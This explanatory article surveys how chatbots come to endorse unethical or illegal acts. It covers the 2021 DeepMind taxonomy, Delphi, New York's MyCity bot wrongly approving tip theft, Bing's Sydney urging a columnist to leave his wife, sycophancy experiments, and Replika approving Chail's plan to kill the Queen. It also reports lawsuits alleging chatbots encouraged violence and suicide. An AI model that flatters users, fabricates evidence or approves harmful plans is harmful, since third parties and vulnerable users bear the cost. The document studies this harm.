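# Language models that encourage users to act unethically or illegally

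## What the harm is and how a model comes to produce it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are systems that learn to predict text. People ask them about marriages, debts, tenants and employees as well as homework. Some of the answers approve of something wrong, such as a lie, a theft or an assault, and if the user then does it, someone else suffers. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, listed this as one of 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*.

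Encouragement is easily confused with assistance and misinformation. Encouragement means approving of, recommending or urging an act, with or without helping the user carry it out. Assistance means giving practical help with an act, with or without approving of it. Misinformation is false or misleading content. Suppose a restaurant owner is thinking of keeping part of the waiters' tips. Falsely telling the owner that the law allows it is misinformation. Telling the owner that he works hardest and deserves the money is encouragement, and explaining how to hide the deduction in the payroll is assistance. One reply can contain all three, but they call for different remedies. Fact-checking would catch the false statement about the law but not the flattering argument for taking the money.

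### Why likely text need not be true or right

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model itself produces only this distribution. Software then draws tokens from it one at a time to make a reply. The user's message and the earlier conversation are to the right of the bar, so they change what is likely to come next.

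Basic training rewards a model for closely matching human writing, which includes novels, jokes, outdated claims and deliberate lies. Even if every false sentence were removed from the training text, the model could still produce new ones. A model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may treat "Leila owns a cat" as fairly likely, though nobody wrote it and it may be untrue. The same applies to advice. The web contains revenge stories and tips for cheating on taxes as well as sermons, and a model can give any of these a high probability whether or not it is right. Developers train the model further to steer its output, which often changes the probabilities a lot, but a likely response can still be false or unethical.

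### The 2021 definition and its edges

Weidinger and colleagues call this harm "Leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions". In their definition, the output endorses unethical or harmful views or behaviour, the endorsement motivates the user, and the user does something harmful that he or she might otherwise not have done. An approving answer to someone who would have acted anyway is still a bad answer, but it does not meet the last condition. That condition is hard to establish because, outside a controlled experiment, nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

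The paper illustrates this with an invented exchange in which a husband writes that he and his wife never stop fighting. The reply cites a fictitious paper, "VanDjik, 2021", according to which "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases and leaves couples happier over five years. The statistic is misinformation, but the implied recommendation to use violence would be wrong even if the statistic were true. The paper still classifies the example as a misinformation harm, which fits the fabricated study better than the endorsement of violence.

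According to the paper, the danger is likely to grow where the user treats the model as a trusted personal assistant or an authority. Elsewhere, the paper supports this with a 2012 experiment by Kim and Sundar, in which users gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots. This effect does not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person. The paper also argues that a model with 99% accuracy may be more hazardous than one with 50%, because people come to rely on the better model and stop checking. It calls the problem "particularly pernicious" when the user did not initially intend to cause harm.

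Intent also separates this harm from the taxonomy's "malicious uses", which cover users who set out to do harm. In all the examples given there, the model assists the user, whether with disinformation, fraud, malicious code or surveillance. If a model misstates the law on owning drugs or weapons and the user unknowingly commits a crime, the case falls under item 2.3.3, on material harm from false or poor information. Endorsement is item 2.3.4. A user who already half intends an assault, asks the model about it and gets approval is harder to classify, because the user had some harmful intent beforehand but the approval may have led them to act. The 2021 wording can include this case, since it treats the user without harmful intent as the worst case, not the only one.

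Weidinger and colleagues label the risk "observed" and describe it as well documented, but the evidence they cite is weaker than this suggests. It consists of tests in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked models to make moral judgements. In one task, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had to match virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour, such as a customer immediately returning excess change. It did only marginally better than random guessing. GPT-3 and other models also failed to predict human ethical judgements on a range of sentences. These results are evidence that models of that time made poor moral judgements, but the tests didn't involve users seeking advice or acting on it, and GPT-3's scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

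The paper does report one striking case of a model endorsing harm, but under the neighbouring item on false information. In that case, also a test, medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it replied "I think you should".

In the 2022 conference version, the endorsement item no longer has its own heading. Weidinger and colleagues still count 21 risks, but they reduce this one to a single sentence in the item on false or poor information in medicine and law. That passage omits the example of the quarrelling couple and the remarks about trusted assistants and users without harmful intent. They also word the evidence more carefully, defining "observed" risks as ones already evidenced in language models and taking the Hendrycks results to indicate that models "may advise unethical behaviours". The merger creates a problem because one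 of the remedies they offer for misinformation, having models look up and cite sources, would not improve a recommendation to hit somebody. Their other suggestion, a blank response on sensitive subjects, would at least prevent such a recommendation.

### Delphi, an attempt to teach moral judgement

One response to poor moral judgement in models is to train them on people's judgements. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI did this in 2021 with a system called Delphi. They compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples of people's verdicts on everyday situations, and trained a model on it to give a short verdict on any situation a user typed in. Delphi could distinguish helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news. Human evaluators accepted 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% of GPT-3's when GPT-3 was given no worked examples.

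The public could try Delphi online, and people soon found that changing a question could reverse its verdict. It gave a favorable verdict on genocide when the user added that it would make everybody happy. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that November that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, got approval for killing one person to save 100 others but disapproval for killing one to save 101. An accuracy of 92% on ordinary test cases is therefore a poor guide to how such a system would respond to a person looking for permission, who can keep rewording the question until the verdict changes.

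Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, also from 2021. They argued that an average of crowdworkers' opinions describes what those workers think, whereas "it's wrong" is a ruling on what somebody ought to do, which cannot be derived from descriptions alone. They also found it unclear who would be responsible for a mistaken ruling. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that describes people's judgements and should not advise anybody. They added that AI systems already make choices with moral content, so declining to teach them morality is not neutral.

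In the later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a predictor of US participants' moral judgements. They acknowledge its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and they explore combining it with explicit moral rules. In doing so, they concede much of the objection. A user who types in a dilemma and reads "it's okay" will probably take it as advice, even though describing moral judgements is different in principle from giving advice.

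### False information with a city's authority behind it

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how an ordinary factual error can lead users to think that something illegal is allowed. The city launched the chatbot in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to help people start and run businesses. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters tested the chatbot five months after launch, and The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (first published in March 2024) compared its answers with the rules.

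Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's answer to whether an employer may take a cut of workers' tips. The answer was yes, on the grounds that employees must report their tips to the employer and "therefore" the employer may take a portion. This conclusion does not follow from the reporting rule, and it is false. Section 196-d of New York Labor Law, *Gratuities* (2024), forbids an employer to demand or accept any part of an employee's gratuities, "directly or indirectly". An employer can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, but that does not allow the employer to keep them.

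Quartz quotes the chatbot's answer on housing as "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." But the NYC Commission on Human Rights explains in *Lawful Source of Income* that the ban on turning away tenants with vouchers covers nearly all rentals. The exceptions are certain rooms in a home that the owner or the owner's family shares, and certain unadvertised units in two-family buildings where the owner or a family member lives. A reporter at The Markup once got the correct answer, but when ten of the newsroom's staff separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

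The chatbot also produced the answer "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free", four years after the city council outlawed the practice. *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires a shop to take cash unless it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card, with exceptions for telephone, mail and internet sales. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, an Associated Press report (Offenhartz, 2024), describes another answer suggesting that an employer may legally fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment.

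These cases fall under item 2.3.3 of the 2021 taxonomy, since an owner who trusts the answer will break the law without knowing it. They still come close to encouragement, because the owner asks "can I?", the model answers "yes, you can", and the loss falls on a waiter or a tenant who is not part of the conversation. The Markup said it was hard to know whether any owner had acted on an answer.

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, arguing that public use is how developers find faults. The city added a more prominent notice against using the responses as legal or professional advice, but a notice on a web page does not by itself change what the model generates. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), reporters then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional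 business advice, and it answered yes.

The chatbot stayed in use for nearly two more years. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) records that auditors still got different answers to identical questions. The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but when the auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures by the number of questions users had asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also found that 50 of 70 user ratings were negative, though the raters were few and self-selected, since users had asked more than 2,200 questions in the same two months. The faults the audit found were mostly failures to answer, rather than permission to break the law. But even at 95% accuracy, one answer in twenty is wrong, and a shopkeeper has no way to tell which answers are wrong.

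Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed ending it as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### A persona that drifts

Encouragement can also come from a chatbot with no official standing, to a user who never asked for advice. In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chat feature in its Bing search engine with a small group that included a New York Times columnist. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes his two-hour session, which began with questions about the chatbot's name and rules. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. The replies turned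 to breaking rules and wanting to be alive. After about an hour they used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and declared love for him.

Roose answered that he was happily married. The replies contradicted him, saying that he and his wife did not love each other and urging him to leave her. He changed the subject to garden rakes and got sensible shopping advice, followed by more declarations of love.

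Next-token prediction suggests an explanation. The model conditions each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so after several pages in the voice of a brooding, lovestruck machine, more of that voice is a likely continuation. Roose similarly wondered whether his questions had set up the context, or whether the model was drawing on science fiction about machines that seduce people. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why it had happened, but thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

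Microsoft's own account, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, traces the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which can confuse the model about which question it is answering. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* includes a second cause, which is that the model tends to reflect the tone of the user's requests.

Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explains that most users found their answers within five turns and that clearing the context would keep the model from getting confused. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six and planned to raise it further. The cap limited the long conversations in which the model drifted, but didn't change the model's tendency to drift in them. In a column a year later, *What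 happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose reports that Microsoft also installed new guardrails and that Sydney had run on an early version of GPT-4.

Telling Roose to leave his wife was harmful personal advice, but leaving one's wife is legal, and he stayed with her. The output was a fairly pure example of encouragement because it gave no practical help and did not depend on a false claim about the law. Roose was, by his own account, a reporter testing the model's limits, so the episode shows what the model could produce under pressure, not what most users encountered.

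Sydney's output contradicted the user, but a model can also cause this harm through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. For example, a man who explains why he had to read his girlfriend's messages may get a warm reply about his need for honesty. This can happen without a fabricated study or a two-hour conversation, and the model usually has only the user's version of events. Training on human ratings can reward such replies. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much.

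## Whether a model's advice changes what people do

The harm that Weidinger and colleagues defined in 2021 occurs only when a model's approval leads someone to do a wrong they might not otherwise have done. Researchers can test this by giving advice to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who got different advice or none. Most of these experiments measure what people think is right or say they would do, but a few measure what people actually do, usually with small sums of money.

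### Moral judgement

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers and one version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

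In both dilemmas, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge dilemma, the majority view depended on which argument people had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source hardly mattered. The advice seemed to have somewhat less effect in the bridge dilemma when it was attributed to ChatGPT, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

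Participants also underestimated the advice's influence on them. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. If they had been right, the judgements they said they would have made without advice would have been alike in both groups, but these still leaned towards the advice each person had read. Fewer participants (67%) thought the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

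The analysis covers only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember advice have probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on everyone who saw it may be smaller. Everyone in the study received advice, so the results can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it or both influenced people.

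*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared 111 people in Japan who answered without advice with 1,814 who received it. GPT-4 wrote the advice, and the study attributed it to either ChatGPT or an expert. Without advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch in the trolley problem, and advice in either direction changed that share. Only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger, and advice had no significant effect on that judgment. Advice to take 90,000 yen immediately rather than 100,000 yen in a year persuaded people when it was attributed to an expert, but not when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

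Ikeda suspects that logical arguments do little to change judgements based on strong negative feelings, such as the horror of pushing someone to their death. Lopsided starting opinions can't be the whole explanation, because only 21.6% of the group without advice preferred a male surgeon with 20 years' experience to a female one with 30, yet advice to choose the man increased that share. This comparison is somewhat unreliable because the group without advice was small and came from a separate survey.

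It is unclear how much the quality of a model's argument affects whether people follow its advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on the trolley problem influenced people's judgments even when it came with no argument. But *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice.

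### Judgement of one's own conduct

Participants in the trolley studies had nothing to gain from either answer. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually wants to be told that they were right, and the model may well oblige. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often this happens in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used three sets of texts:

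- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers had voted against all of these posters.
- 6,560 statements describing problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

A language model then sorted the answers, and the researchers calculated each model's action endorsement rate:

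action endorsement rate = answers that clearly affirm the action ÷ (answers that clearly affirm it + answers that clearly do not)

The affirmation rate is the share of a model's clear answers that affirm the action, so it leaves out unclear answers. On the problematic statements the average rate was 47%, but the median model gave a clear answer to only 1,432 of the 6,560. A model with that many clear answers and the average rate would have endorsed about 670 of the actions, or roughly one in ten.

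One in ten is still a lot when the statements include forging a signature. The unclear answers may also do harm, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Approval can also sound neutral. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

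The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers chose only posters who had lost the vote.

The study's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, could mean percentage points or a relative increase. On the requests for advice, where the gap was 48%, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it more often on either reading, at about 87% if the gap is in percentage points and about 58% if it is a relative increase. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39%, which suggests percentage points.

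Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such approval affects people. In each experiment, some participants got a reply that endorsed their behaviour and others got one that disapproved of it. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The percentages below compare those who got an endorsement with those who got disapproval.

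| Experiment | Participants | Situation | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined being in a dispute and read a warm or machine-like reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined being in a dispute and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 3 | 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

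The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. A chat may not shift people's existing views of their own quarrels as easily as views they have just formed about imaginary ones. The drop is still noticeable for a single conversation, and the endorsing model expressed approval of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

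A machine-like reply had the same effect on these judgements as a warm one. In experiment 2b, people trusted the reply less and rated it lower when a label led them to believe an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger on those who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in experiments 2a and 3 they were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

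The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the gap could come from disapproving replies making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. That would be a benefit of criticism rather than a harm of flattery. The ratings also measure intentions, not behaviour. The closest evidence on behaviour is an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, though it is easier to apologise in a letter written for a researcher than in person. In these letters, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

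Critics have focused on the comparison with humans. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they also flatter. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, conceding that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant at once. They added that the result held when they replaced Reddit's judgements with crowdworkers', but left open whether friends and relatives would differ more or less from the models. The objection affects the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another.

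### Decisions with money at stake

The clearest evidence that AI advice can change conduct comes from a game in which people can earn more by lying. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a random tenth of participants. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports would average 3.5 across a large group, so a higher average means some people lied.

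To get the advice, the researchers paid 367 other people to write short texts promoting either honesty or dishonesty. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source model with 6 billion parameters, on these texts and had it generate its own. Each participant in the main experiment read either one text, written by a person or the model, or no text.

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Advice promoting dishonesty raised the average to 4.59 when it came from an AI and 4.58 when it came from a person. Honest reporting would produce a six 17% of the time, but 21% of people reported one without advice, and 32% did after AI advice promoting dishonesty. AI advice promoting honesty left the average at 4.00, although there was still much lying to reduce. This suggests that advice works best when it recommends what people are already tempted to do.

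Disclosure made no difference here either. Participants who knew that an AI had written the dishonest advice reported 4.61 on average, against 4.59 among those who knew only that there was a 50% chance of it. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with GPT-2 and 1,572 people. Two players earned money only if they reported the same number, so a high report also helped the partner. The first player reported 4.22 on average both without advice and after honest AI advice, and 4.99 after dishonest AI advice. None of these experiments gives much sign that telling people they are reading AI advice protects them, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

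Advice may work partly by giving people an excuse. In the GPT-J experiment, people who knew the source of their advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale), although they still held themselves mostly responsible. Other people partly accept the excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. The evaluators punished selfishness less when it followed selfish advice than when it followed no advice, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

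GPT-2 and GPT-J are far weaker than today's chatbots, and participants read a fixed text that the researchers had designed to promote lying or honesty. Later experiments have used stronger models in live conversation, with less consistent results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later reported having followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and the advice was mostly about ordinary matters such as health, so they show that people are willing to follow AI advice, but not that they are willing to follow advice to do wrong.

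*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a real decision and found no clear effect. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 chose to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study, with 572 people including the human advisers, was too small to rule out that talking to the chatbot reduced donations by several pounds.

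The same study offers a fairer human comparison than Reddit, whose users, as Maier and colleagues point out, tend to be argumentative. Using prompts from the Cheng study to classify the conversations, they found that 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The models flattered more than people in the same role did, but this didn't measurably change how much participants gave. One reason may be that affirming a plan doesn't change it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the user, and when it named a sum the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Leib's dishonest texts pushed everyone in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic adviser mostly confirms what each person already prefers. If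 so, flattery would matter most for people who are already inclined to do something wrong.

A model that developers instruct to persuade can change behaviour, but not reliably. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants could then act on their decision in ways they believed were real.

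People who had talked to the model were more willing than the card readers to sign a petition about the policy, but no more willing to donate part of their bonus to a group campaigning on it. They were also more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen investments. For supplements, the model had no significant effect on spending or seeking advice. In the policy experiments, explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make the model significantly better at changing behaviour. None of the choices was unethical in itself, so these experiments measure persuasion in general more than encouragement to do wrong.

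### From small lies to serious crime

The worst a participant in the GPT-J experiment could do was overstate a die roll and take an extra £2.50 from a research budget. Akbulut and colleagues explain that experiments stop at this level because inducing real harm in participants is indefensible. Experiments may also be too small to detect rare harms. If bad advice led one user in 10,000 to commit an assault, an experiment with 2,000 people would most likely record no assaults, while a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to tens of thousands of them.

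It is unclear whether the measured effects would be larger or smaller for serious crimes. Most people object much more firmly to violence than to exaggerating a die roll. In Ikeda's study, a paragraph of argument did not persuade participants to push a man off a bridge, which suggests that such objections can withstand a short text. But the experiments expose ordinary volunteers to only one short text or a few conversations. Someone with a grievance may talk to the same chatbot every day for months, and may already be close to acting. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce that situation in an experiment, so the evidence on serious crime comes from individual cases.

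## Crimes and plots linked to chatbots, and who is legally responsible

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

The case a court has examined most closely is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had spent three weeks talking to a companion chatbot, one that plays a lasting character such as a friend or partner. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the dates of Chail's preparations and of his conversations with the chatbot.

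Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in India. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the armed forces, and he later accepted that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family. He had already chosen his target, and had bought the crossbow on 9 November, when he joined Replika on 2 December. Users of the app create an artificial companion, and Chail named his Sarai.

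On 5 December he told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. RTÉ's *Man jailed for nine years for threatening to kill queen with crossbow* quotes its reply, which the prosecution read out in court: "Absolutely I do". When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. But when he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.

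Chail told the police that while hiding in the castle grounds he remembered this answer and realised he was not a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up. The account depends largely on police interviews two months later, since Chail did not give evidence in court. If it is right, the chatbot that supported the attack also helped to stop it.

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought he had been psychotic and that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts left him "particularly vulnerable to the encouragement" the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought Chail was not psychotic and knew he was talking to an AI, but also thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Dr Hafferty described an emotional and sexual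 relationship with a chatbot that Chail continued to believe was real for months.

Chail told Brown that the figures he thought of as angels, including Sarai, had never told him to kill the Queen, "just encouraged him". He also said the prospect of joining Sarai after death was a big motive. On Christmas Eve, the chatbot had agreed that they would be united in death. This may have mattered more than its approval of the plan, because it gave him a reason not to fear the guards.

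Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day but had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and five more years on licence. He shortened the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder but made no separate allowance for the chatbot.

The dates rule out Replika as the cause of Chail's plan, but both Brown and Blackwood thought it might have reinforced the plan. Reinforcement can meet the 2021 definition of the harm, because a person with a plan and a weapon may still lose his nerve. Chail repeatedly asked the chatbot for reassurance, which suggests he had some doubt, but nobody can establish whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

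### What the civil suits allege

Hilliard was sentencing Chail and did not have to consider whether Replika's maker was responsible. In the United States, victims and relatives have sued developers to hold them responsible. Their complaints give one side's account and quote the most damaging messages.

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. One family alleged that when their 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it could understand why some children kill their parents. He did not kill anyone. The alleged reply encouraged violence but did not help him carry it out. The company declined to comment on the suit but said it had guardrails on what its chatbots could say to teenagers.

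The suit over Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that the chatbot itself came up with the plot. He first used Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports his father's allegations that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and that it guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and leave no witnesses. By his father's account, Gavalas went to the area armed with knives to intercept a truck, which never appeared, and killed himself a few days later.

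Google responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence, told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Google also said that "AI models are not perfect". If the father's account is right, Gavalas, unlike Chail, had no plan before the conversations began. Checking this would require the full logs, because a few selected passages can make a model appear to have started a story that the user began.

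The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, mostly concern help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. Prosecutors say it advised him on time, place and weapons, and the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The company says ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

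James Gates alleged in a November 2026 complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged his wife's mistrust of him as their marriage failed and then helped her plan to poison him, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. When she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her "you're asking it for exactly the right reason". The suit makes nine legal claims and also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). OpenAI said that it had banned the user and given information to the police. Prosecutors had charged the wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, so no court has found that she poisoned him.

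Some of the earliest suits ended without a judgment. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle a Florida suit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, and four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. Clare Duffy of CNN could not obtain the terms. A settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent for later courts.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoid delusions about her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was about overlap with a similar case in state court. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

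### Product, speech or somebody else's content

Many of these suits rely on strict product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care. The rule applies only to products. Character.AI argued in its defence against Garcia that it provides a service and that ideas are not products, as quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Google likewise argues in the Gavalas case that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, that label would settle whether the rule applies if a court accepted it.

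Plaintiffs reply that companies design chatbots, release them to the public and can make them safer. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a suicide case in which the parents apply a traditional test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that strict liability compensates visible injuries but may discourage systems whose larger benefits a court cannot see. His objection supports requiring proof of carelessness, but it would not excuse a careless developer.

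The leading ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's lawyers celebrated the ruling in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), while a commentary on Mondaq describes the product question as still open. Both readings are defensible because Conway accepted the theory for the purpose of letting the case continue, but the parties settled before anyone had to prove a defect.

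Character.AI's broader defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from lawsuits for damages as well as from statutes. Courts have long dismissed claims that a song, film or game drove somebody to violence. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that speech loses its protection as incitement only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chatbot's approval of a plan for next week would rarely meet this test.

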